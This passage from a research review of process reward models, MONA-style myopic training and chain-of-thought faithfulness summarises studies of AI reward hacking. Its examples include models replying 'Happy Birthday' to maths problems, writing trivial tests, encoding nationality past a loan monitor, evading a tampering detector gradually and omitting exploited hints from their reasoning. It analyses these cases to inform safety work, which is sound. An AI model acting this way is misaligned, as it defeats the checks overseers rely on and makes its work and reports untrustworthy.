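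These figures come from the best version of each model saved during training, so they don't show what happened later. At around step 270, the PRM-only reward began to rise while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply to maths problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The researchers saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The minimum rule delayed the gaming by a few hundred steps but didn't prevent the collapse into empty text, nor did it in Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen run, which also used the minimum.

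*Stop Summation* says the collapse happens because a PRM scores each step using only the question and the steps so far, so the score can't reflect that nothing follows. "Thank you." is absurd as an entire solution, but the PRM scores it only as an opening step, which might be harmless, though odd.

Fixing one incentive sometimes created another. In one version of the training, the credit calculation unintentionally penalised solutions with more steps. The PRM identified new steps by the blank lines before them, so the model stopped leaving blank lines and wrote its entire solution as one step. The PRM could then no longer score the parts of the solution separately.

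Treating each step as a separate episode, as Uesato and colleagues did, would remove the reward for padding, because no step would earn anything from later steps. But an empty line would still earn more (0.99) than a useful one (0.8). This weakness comes from how each step is judged, so it is separate from the multi-step reward hacking that myopic optimisation is meant to stop.

### Is gaming inevitable?

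DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a leading reasoning model in January 2025, tried PRMs while developing it and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

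DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but decided that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefits were too small to justify the extra computation. It relied instead on rules that check answers and on language models that compare an answer with a known correct one, and reports that both resist reward hacking well. It acknowledges that checking answers this way is much harder for long or open-ended writing, where people may disagree about what is correct.

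This is useful testimony from people who had a strong commercial reason to make PRMs work. But their account is short and includes no measurements of the gaming, and they state that their failure doesn't show PRMs can't work.

Later results suggest that "inevitably" is too strong for training runs of ordinary length. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM that writes out an explanation before it judges each step. To label the training data without answer keys, they had a model check every solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. Rewards from this PRM raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths tests from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for rewards based on the true answers.

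Rahman and colleagues first had to close off several exploits. At first, when the model failed to solve a problem, it would add a different one that it could solve. The PRM gave full marks based on the added problem, while accuracy on the test questions fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by rewarding only solutions with exactly one answer section, one boxed answer and nothing after it.

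The more successful reward was also less step-based than it sounds. The PRM examined every step, but the 47.4% came from rewarding its single yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward that depended directly on the steps:

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution).

Suppose a solution gets a "no" overall and has one wrong step out of five, for a reward of 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. Splitting the four good steps into 19 smaller ones raises the reward to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38 without improving the mathematics. The model learned to do this, and its rewards rose steadily, but its final accuracy was lower than with any other reward based on this PRM. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

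Verdicts on individual steps were more useful for dividing a solution's credit among its steps than for adding to that credit. In the best-performing version, correct steps in accepted solutions got credit, incorrect steps in rejected solutions got blame, and all other steps got neither. This version averaged 44.0% on three of the tests, compared with 41.1% when every step in a solution got the same credit or blame. Even so, the researchers had to add a penalty to stop the model from splitting its steps.

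The results support using careful judges, and the idea that looking at steps helps a judge reach a better verdict. They are less encouraging about rewarding a model for each step. All the tests were in mathematics, so Rahman and colleagues could always compare the PRM's rewards with true accuracy and see when a formula had failed.

### Keeping the rewards honest

The most common remedy is to combine step rewards with a check on the outcome. *Stop Summation* prevented the late collapse into "Happy Birthday" by using the correct answers for just 800 of the 8,000 problems. A model that writes only greetings gets all 800 wrong, and the lost reward discourages this behavior.

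Combining a PRM's scores with answer checks can still fail. In another run that used both, the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. After 360 steps, the model began producing long, highly repetitive solutions that still had the right answer. The answer check rewarded them, and the PRM, which hadn't been trained on such repetition, didn't mark them down. Training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers reran it with no reward for solutions that a program flagged as repetitive, the model learned forms of repetition that the program couldn't detect.

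In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026), Zhao, Cao and Hu found the same tension in a very different task. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers using a command line and tools for inspecting pictures and sound, often over dozens of turns. The reward combined a Gemini model's scores for each action with a separate score for the final result.

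At first, the step rewards helped the model use its tools better and look at the footage more often. Later, it reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its step rewards kept rising, but it completed fewer tasks and its final results got worse. By the end of training, it scored lower on three of the four kinds of task than a model trained on outcomes alone.

Zhao and colleagues then tried phasing out the step rewards. They kept them at full weight for the first 20 of 50 updates, reduced them to zero over the next ten, and used only outcomes after that. The overall score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcomes alone. The gain was largest on the longest task, in which the model adds sound and transitions to a rough cut:

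| Reward during training | Score on the longest task |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.152 |
| Outcomes only | 0.201 |
| Outcomes and step rewards throughout | 0.239 |
| Outcomes, with step rewards phased out | 0.293 |

This is a sensible way to use step rewards if the aim is performance. The model learns good habits from them while it is still too weak to learn much from outcomes, and they stop before it has learned to exploit them. But this leaves the process unsupervised in the later stages of training, when the model is most capable. The outcome score for this longest task also came entirely from another AI judge, so with longer training the model could in principle have learned to game that too.

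Another approach is to give the step reward only when the outcome is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this to train a model that judges answers. The model reads two answers to a question, writes critiques of them and picks the one it considers better. Because there are only two options, it can often pick correctly for bad reasons. Across several strong models, roughly 20 to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled those written by people.

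The model could game this reward too, depending on how resemblance was measured. Suppose a person made two important points, and the model makes ten, including both of those. Its *recall*, the share of the person's points that it covers, is 1. Its *precision*, the share of its own points that match the person's, is only 0.2. Rewarding recall therefore encourages a model to say as much as possible, and the researchers found that it tended to cause reward hacking. They chose the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.33 here. Only critiques that scored above 0.5 earned the extra reward.

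The full reward for a wrong choice was 0, however impressive the critique looked. A right choice earned 1, or somewhat more if the critique was good. For questions without a human critique, a second model predicted the reward, and the researchers kept retraining it as the judge's writing changed. Otherwise, the judge would have drifted towards critiques that the second model had never learned to assess. DeepSeek considered this kind of retraining too expensive.

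Dropping step rewards altogether has its own problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines how models cheat on science benchmarks, conjectures that training on final answers teaches them to guess an answer and then check it. Guessing earns more reward than giving up, and the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. The paper suggests penalising a bad process as well as a bad outcome. It doesn't test this, but the idea fits the results above, in which each kind of reward compensates for some of the other's weaknesses.

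Most of these remedies need an outcome that developers can check and trust. Ought hoped to use process-based supervision for questions that have no such outcome, like long-range forecasts and government policy. A developer training a forecasting system can't check even a tenth of its forecasts for 2055. Remedies that don't need an outcome, such as format rules, tend to block one exploit at a time, and developers usually learn which rules they need by watching accuracy fall.

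### Dangerous, or merely useless?

A model that replies "Happy Birthday" to a geometry problem has gamed its reward, but it hardly seems a threat. Ought was worried about systems that corrupt sensors or institutions to raise their scores. This model learned to repeat a text that the PRM overrates, and did nothing to the PRM, the labels or any person. Any developer who read a few of its answers would notice the problem, and nobody would want to use the model.

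This resembles the careless but noticeable work that Christiano preferred to hidden errors. On this view, replacing outcome rewards with step rewards could be an improvement even if models game both, because the worst result of gaming step rewards is a broken product rather than a disaster.

Fluent nonsense is more worrying because it is harder to notice. The policy trained with the Skywork PRM wrote elaborate derivations, and Tiwari and colleagues knew they were bad mainly because they had the correct answers. An AI medical or policy adviser trained in the same way could write persuasive reports that contain serious errors. Its developer might see only the rising reward and conclude that the system was improving. People could then be harmed by following its advice, even though nothing had been tampered with. If human auditors supplied the scores instead of a PRM, the same pressure would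 favour reports that persuade the auditors.

The lack of tampering in these experiments is also weak evidence that models wouldn't tamper. Most of the models could only write text about mathematics, so they had nothing to tamper with. The trailer-editing agent had a command line, and the worst it did was make pointless tool calls. But it had 9 billion parameters and trained for only 50 updates, so its behavior is little evidence of what a frontier model would do with similar access over a much longer training run.

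Some evidence suggests that harmless gaming can lead to something worse. Besides the sabotage that Anthropic found, Yang and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to exploit their rewards went on to pretend to share their developers' aims. Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey that a model that practises many small exploits may learn, as a general lesson, that satisfying the evaluator is a separate task from doing the work. The PRM experiments measured rewards and accuracy, so they didn't test for this. A model that has collapsed into writing one sentence probably has little left to generalise, so a better test would use a model that still works well while gaming some of its step rewards.

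The harm gaming can do also depends on what the steps are. A step in a maths solution is a line of text, which can usually do no worse than mislead its reader. An agent's step might be sending an email, deleting a file or changing someone's access rights. If a PRM overrates such an action, training will make the agent take it more often, and the action will do its damage before anyone compares the reward with the outcome.

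## Does ignoring later results stop multi-step reward hacking?

Scoring each action more accurately doesn't help much against a plan whose steps all look harmless. Another approach is to stop rewarding an agent for what its actions make possible later.

Uesato and colleagues argued in 2022, alongside their maths experiments, that ignoring later results stops multi-step reward hacking. Their example was an assistant that nudges users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a nudge on Monday improves ratings for the rest of the week, training reinforces it only when those later ratings count towards the reward for Monday's action.

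A developer could instead keep rewarding total satisfaction and penalise tampering whenever someone finds it. Uesato and colleagues objected that this works only for tampering people can detect, and that it is hard to tell whether a system has changed what its users want. They said that their argument for process-based supervision, like some others, still needed experimental support. Two of them had already tested a purer version of the idea in a simulated world.

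### Rating an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an agent can influence every channel through which people give it feedback. An overseer rates how desirable each action is overall, including its long-term effects, and that rating is the only reward the action receives in training. This removes the reward for setting up future tampering, but an action can still corrupt its own rating if the rating comes after the action.

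Suppose an agent can either do its work, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates 0. The button adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives, which is the rating for the press itself. Pressing therefore earns 10 and working earns 1, so even a completely short-sighted agent learns to press the button.

*Decoupled approval* changes which action the overseer rates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the query action. Training then makes the query action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

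If the agent presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 5 to the rating, whichever action the query names. The average rating is then 6 for working and 5 for pressing. Working still leads by 1, as it would without the button, so training favours working.

In general, the agent receives the rating

δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where δ(s, k) is the overseer's true approval of query k in state s, and c(s′) is the corruption that results from the action the agent actually took. The corruption doesn't depend on the query, so on average it raises or lowers the ratings of all queries equally. For one standard training algorithm, Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update is exactly the one that uncorrupted ratings would produce.

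The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every rating, and the paper acknowledges that many realistic kinds of tampering don't work that way. For example, an agent might persuade the overseer to admire people who press buttons. If this happens half the time and raises the rating for pressing from 0 to 10, pressing gets an average rating of 5 while working stays at 1, so decoupling gives no protection.

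They tested the method in REALab, a three-dimensional simulated world in which an agent collects apples. REALab stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the feedback sent by more than 10.

They tried two common training algorithms. Q-learning estimates how good each action is, while policy gradients adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

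| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-sighted approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Short-sighted approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
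| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate at which agents disturb them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from short-sighted approval without decoupling. Those agents threw a block if they came across one on the way to the apples, but they didn't take extra steps to create chances to tamper. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect of short-sightedness alone probably depends on the task.

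The detector's failure supports their later objection to penalising tampering. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The results for short-sighted and decoupled training are averages of only two runs each. The overseer was unrealistically good because it was a network trained on the true rewards. *REALab* (2020) acknowledges that the blocks are less involved in the agent's task than people are in real work, so tampering is less likely in the simulation.

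### What MONA rewards

MONA, the Google DeepMind method introduced earlier, keeps the short-sighted training but rates the action the agent actually takes. In state sᵢ, training favours the action a that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task and rᴬ is the overseer's foresight approval. Later rewards, which ordinary reinforcement learning would add, don't count. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, provided the overseer can see why each step is worthwhile.

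Farquhar and colleagues use a *causal influence diagram* to work out what each agent has a reason to influence. The diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to something that counts towards its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state:

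aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → r_T.

Here T is the last step. The agent therefore has a reason to control all the later states and rewards. For a MONA agent, only two paths lead to anything that counts:

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ.

A MONA agent provably has control incentives over the state, immediate reward and approval at the current step, but over nothing later. Its current action still affects later rewards, but training doesn't credit the action for them.

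An agent can still gain approval by making the overseer think that its current action will turn out well, even if it won't. If the overseer rates the action before the agent carries it out, the action can't physically corrupt its own rating, but a misleading explanation could still distort it. Farquhar and colleagues say developers can let the agent explain itself, but warn that this may make single-step hacking more likely.

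The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The first move of a hack might happen to look useful for its own sake, in which case training would reinforce it and the agent could stumble into the rest. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks. That seems right as long as the overseer is fairly competent, because few harmful plans will look good at every step by chance. (A model might also pursue later rewards because of goal misgeneralisation, which MONA doesn't directly address.)

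### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem. Another copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The first copy then wrote a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed, with a small penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

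One problem was to sort a list of numbers. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned its input unchanged and passed every test, because the test list was already in order. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

Suppose the judge gives full marks to both trivial and thorough tests, and the program passes all ten trivial tests but only eight thorough ones. With γ at 1, the credit for writing the tests is as follows.

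| Tests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests. MONA favours neither trivial nor varied tests, since this judge doesn't reward coverage. The MONA agent's more varied tests therefore presumably came from behaviour it already had before this training, which MONA didn't discourage.

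Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. The ordinary agents earned more reward in training, but their code did worse on thorough held-out tests, so a developer who compared only training rewards would have chosen the worse agents. Both kinds of agent tried multi-step hacks during training, so the MONA agents had discovered them too.

In the loan experiment, the same model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was instructed to identify the relevant factors, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the applications and biased the recorded answers so that nationality predicted them 100% of the time, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted them 70% of the time.

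The agent earned 1 for matching the recorded answer and −1 for missing it. Without using nationality, the best average it could get was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

An agent that used information about nationality could score 1. The ordinary agents scored well above 0.4, although the monitor almost never penalised their summaries. These agents had learned to pass on information about nationality in a form the monitor missed. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the monitor penalised them just as rarely.

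Farquhar and colleagues tested whether nationality was influencing the decisions by changing it in each application and keeping everything else the same, including the recorded answer. The ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed. The results were similar across five training runs for each method, and also when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

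Part of the ordinary agents' hack would have worked without a coordinated plan. Early in training, their summaries also influenced an unchanged copy of the model that made the decision in their place. Later, the hack depended more on the agents' own trained decision-making, so the two steps had begun to work together. The early result matters because a trick that exploits a reader's existing habits could need only one step.

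The third environment was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 on every step. It was supposed to push in one box, and the episode ended when the camera detected the box going in. The agent could instead block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

Suppose the intended solution takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25. The total rewards are

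1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90 for the intended solution,
2 − 25 × 0.01 = 1.75 for the hack.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the hack, even though it takes longer. The MONA researchers simulated an overseer who valued each position by how well an ideal policy for pushing in a single box would do from there. Moving a box towards the camera doesn't help with that plan, and the agent gets no credit for a second box it might score later. The fully myopic agent learned to push in one box.

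Short-sighted agents might avoid a hack only because they never find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by starting MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training replaced the hack with the intended behaviour, and took about as many steps as learning that behaviour from scratch.

The MONA paper also reports a failed experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with signals but never settled on a stable arrangement, and ended up bidding much as they did under MONA. So ordinary training doesn't always find a profitable multi-step hack, at least within one experiment.

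### The same rewards, credited differently

In the coding and loan experiments, the two kinds of agent received the same supervision at every step. The same judge scored their tests and the same monitor read their summaries. The only difference was whether the first step also got credit for the second step's reward. Agents learned to hack with this credit and stayed honest without it.

The camera experiment gave a similar result. The researchers kept a perfect overseer in place and increased the number of future steps whose rewards counted towards an action. As that number grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

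**Step rewards alone therefore did not protect the MONA agents, because the agents that hacked had them too.** If training passes later rewards back to earlier steps, a model learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high score. The loan monitor was a form of process supervision, since it checked how the agent prepared a decision and not the decision itself, but the ordinary agents satisfied it almost perfectly while doing what it was supposed to prevent.

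These experiments therefore give no reason to expect protection from multi-step hacking when a developer adds up a PRM's scores over a whole solution. Uesato and colleagues trained a model on maths word problems without passing credit back to earlier steps, but such problems couldn't show whether this made the model safer.

The MONA experiments come closer than the maths studies to testing Ought's safety argument, because the agents had a real opportunity to cheat. They support the argument for systems in which each step earns only its own reward, but not the broader idea that checking a system's steps makes it safe.

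The researchers designed all three environments to contain a profitable hack. This is a reasonable way to isolate the cause of hacking, but it doesn't show how often such hacks occur elsewhere. The language models also took only two steps per episode. In the coding experiment, the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and they think this subtly affected its learning. The direction of the results is convincing, but they don't justify expecting the same clean separation in an agent that works for hours on a real codebase.

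### What the overseer can look at

Farquhar and colleagues then tried a different source of approval in the loan experiment. An unchanged copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was still myopic and no longer had a reason to coordinate with its own later step, but it still hacked the reward by learning to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality.

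Math-Shepherd's completion-based labels have the same weakness, and Farquhar and colleagues cite that method among those their requirements for approval rule out.

They describe a range of ways to produce approval, which the table lists from roughly the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
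| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can't learn plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a hack to score well and approve it for that reason |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the score | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are nearly those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
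| Lets the agent finish the task for real and looks at the score | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

With a prediction market, a more accurate forecast can make approval less safe. In the loan experiment, traders might notice that a summary reveals nationality and correctly predict a high score, but they would have no reason to tell the overseer why. The overseer would then approve the summary and reinforce the hack without understanding it. Approval protects people only if someone judges whether the plan itself is acceptable, not just how well it is predicted to score.

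Overseers can still draw on their experience of what has worked before, as long as they don't rate an action by watching what it leads to.

Raters can sometimes judge better when they see the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated outcome of an AI's advice. A rater who saw a user buy the wrong camera after cheerful advice would probably mark the advice down. But using outcomes this way could make multi-step hacks possible again, so Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep approval separate from outcomes and find other ways to reduce flattery.

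### Hacks that need only one step

MONA does not prevent an undesired action that earns a high reward by itself. In the coding environment, an agent could have written thorough tests and then a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. Only the second step would have involved cheating, so short-sighted training could have rewarded it. The one-sentence answers that got undeserved high scores from the Qwen PRM were also single-step hacks.

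Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to find and prevent. But this depends on the size of a step. They define a step as ending when the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. If an agent writes a thousand-line program and runs it before anyone looks, that is one step, and the overseer has to understand the whole program to judge it.

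Developers can divide the work into smaller steps, ideally the largest ones they can judge accurately. But an agent with smaller steps depends more on the overseer's foresight, because less of the task's own reward arrives within each step. A very capable agent might also be able to do serious harm in a step that looks small. Farquhar and colleagues say that keeping steps short enough could strongly constrain such systems, but that nobody knows how strongly.

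A compromise is to credit each action only with the rewards from a fixed number of later steps. In the grid, a longer horizon often helped the agent solve the task, especially when the overseer's ratings contained random errors, but it also made hacking more likely. When the researchers required more boxes to block the camera, the agent could safely use a longer horizon.

A developer who knew the length of the shortest hack could set the horizon just below it. In practice, developers don't know that length, so they have to guess conservatively. Even a short horizon can fail if the first steps of a hack earn a good reward within it.

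### Strategies the overseer can't see

An agent trained with MONA also can't use good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, a move that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty learning such a move, because human overseers wouldn't have approved of it in advance.

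Giving up moves like AlphaGo's Move 37 makes little sense in Go, where the developer wants to win. Giving them up makes more sense when developers trust neither the outcome measure nor their own ability to tell a brilliant strategy from a harmful one, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for those cases.

MONA is less limiting than copying an expert. Suppose a chess player rates each legal move by how well they would expect to do if they played on from there. They may find a better move than their instinctive choice. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always picks the highest-rated action does at least as well as the expert if these ratings are accurate. If the ratings instead reflect perfect play from each position, the agent is optimal.

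These results concern ideal ratings, but real overseers make mistakes, and a longer horizon doesn't always fix them. In a small example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 in total, while an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent chooses a path that looks better over two steps and gives up one that would have turned out well.

In 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it for the AI systems of the time. Developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking, so better monitoring was an easier first response. The researchers made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers didn't trust their monitor to find them.

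They give the example of an agent that developers train to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can send ransomware, but a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers use the scanner's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to disguise the code instead of abandoning the ransomware. They compare this to a weak antibiotic that leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, disguising the code brings no extra approval unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

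The case for waiting to use MONA is weaker than it was in 2025, because METR has since found cheating in a frontier model. Wang and colleagues list MONA among the ways to address deception by AI agents. But developers can still detect a lot of reward hacking, and we don't know how much would be lost by using MONA on long, valuable tasks. It would be reasonable to try it first on tasks where an agent can affect its own evaluation.

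### Chatbots already learn this way

Ordinary training from human feedback resembles MONA in some ways. People typically rate individual replies from a chatbot, and the developer trains it to write replies that would get high ratings. Each reply is its own episode, so training doesn't reward it for leading to higher ratings later in the conversation. The raters also usually judge whether a reply seems helpful without seeing what happens when someone follows its advice.

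Suppose a chatbot could ask a leading question in its first reply that makes the user easier to please with its second. Training on a separate rating for each reply doesn't reinforce the question unless raters happen to like it. Separate ratings don't prevent flattery, because it can raise the rating of the reply that contains it. Human-feedback training does teach models to flatter, as we would expect from the argument about single-step hacks.

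Human-feedback training that rates each reply separately is roughly the fully myopic case of MONA, with approval as the only reward. MONA differs mainly in that it can combine approval with an immediate reward from the task, such as whether a program runs, and can count a few later rewards if the developer wants more capability and accepts more risk.

Many developers therefore have to decide whether to keep a protection they already have. When they move from rating single replies to rewarding an agent for the result of a long task, each early action earns credit for everything that follows. This helps teach persistence and planning, but it also creates the incentive that led agents to write trivial tests and block a camera.

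### Replacing the perfect overseer

The camera experiment's simulated overseer had access to the value of the intended behaviour in every position. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to its ratings, but a real overseer's errors are unlikely to be random. An agent could find the actions that the overseer consistently misjudges, much as other models learned to exploit PRMs.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test overseers that learn from data. Heath first checked DeepMind's released results for the camera grid. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the released data, not a new training run, so they are not independent evidence that the result replicates.

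Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one to predict the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict the chance that it would lead to a hack. The approval was the first prediction minus the second, so an action with predicted chances of 0.6 and 0.1 would get an approval of 0.5.

The best agent trained with this overseer never hacked, but neither would an agent that stood still. The trained agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and evidently failed at the task in nearly all the rest.

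The most likely explanation is that the agent had barely trained. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, the agent might learn to behave as intended or to exploit the classifiers.

One of the classifiers in Heath's overseer also specifically predicted hacking, an advantage that MONA is supposed to make unnecessary. MONA is most attractive when nobody knows what the hack will look like. A harder test would be to train an overseer without any examples of hacking, give the agent a full-length training run, and check whether the agent learns to do the task before it learns to fool the overseer.

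## Do the written steps show how the model reached its answer?

A process reward model (PRM) scores the text a model writes, and an overseer who asks an agent to explain an action before approving it also relies on such text. Rewarding that text shapes the model's reasoning only if the text is the reasoning or the answer at least depends on it. Researchers call this property *faithfulness*, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as the extent to which the written steps match the process inside the model that produced the answer.

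Uesato and colleagues warned in their maths study that most of the reasoning may happen in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes to produce each word. They thought this mattered most in domains where a model might deceive people. They made an exception for strictly modular systems, which are close to what Ought wanted to build.

Correct steps can still be unfaithful, meaning they don't show how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has memorised the answer to a maths problem, 73. It writes a correct derivation ending in 73, and a PRM marks every step correct. Trace error, which counts wrong steps behind right answers, is zero. But the derivation had no influence on the answer, so rewarding it teaches the model to write good derivations and may not teach it to use them.

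### Testing an explanation

A network's reasoning is hard to read directly, so researchers change something that should affect the answer and see whether the answer and the explanation change together. In the most common test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added, such as a note saying that the user favours B. If the model switches to B, the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the note.

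Researchers can also edit the reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the part they changed. They can also test a model without editing its reasoning, by asking whether one river is longer than another and then asking the question the other way round. If the model answers yes both times and gives a plausible argument for each, at least one argument is probably a rationalisation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints. It found less, but still some, in reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

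Hint tests need a correction, because the model might have chosen B anyway. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how OpenAI samples many answers with and without the hint. Suppose a model picks B in 6 of 30 attempts without it and in 24 of 30 with it. The hint raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.8, so it accounts for roughly

(0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75%

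of the B answers. A perfectly honest model might therefore mention the hint in only 18 of those 24 attempts, and a simple count would make it look less faithful than it is.

### How often models mention the hint

The best-known measurements come from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested two reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results and repeats the test on 12 models whose trained weights are public. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) ran a similar test that also included models not trained for reasoning. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer.

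| Who ran the test | Model | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of the 12 | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | 89.9% |

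DeepSeek-R1 got 59% on one test and 39% on another, so these rates depend on the test as well as the model. They also depend on who judges the reasoning. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

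In the Anthropic experiment that matters most for process-based supervision, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward (reward hacking), but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A supervisor reading their steps would usually have seen an ordinary argument for the answer. But the hints gave the answer away, so the models didn't need to work anything out in writing. The test therefore measures what models tend to leave out when they don't need the written steps. They might be much less able to leave out their reasoning on a task they can't do without writing.

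Agents also come across influences in less obvious places, such as the results of tool calls. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of which side someone preferred. The signs appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. They then checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

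All 15 models recorded the decision to follow a preference less often when the sign of it came through a tool than through a user message, and also when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. If half of all answers follow the preference, and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 30% of all answers follow the preference without recording the decision. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. This is discouraging for anyone who supervises agents by reading their reasoning, because agents get much of their information through tools.

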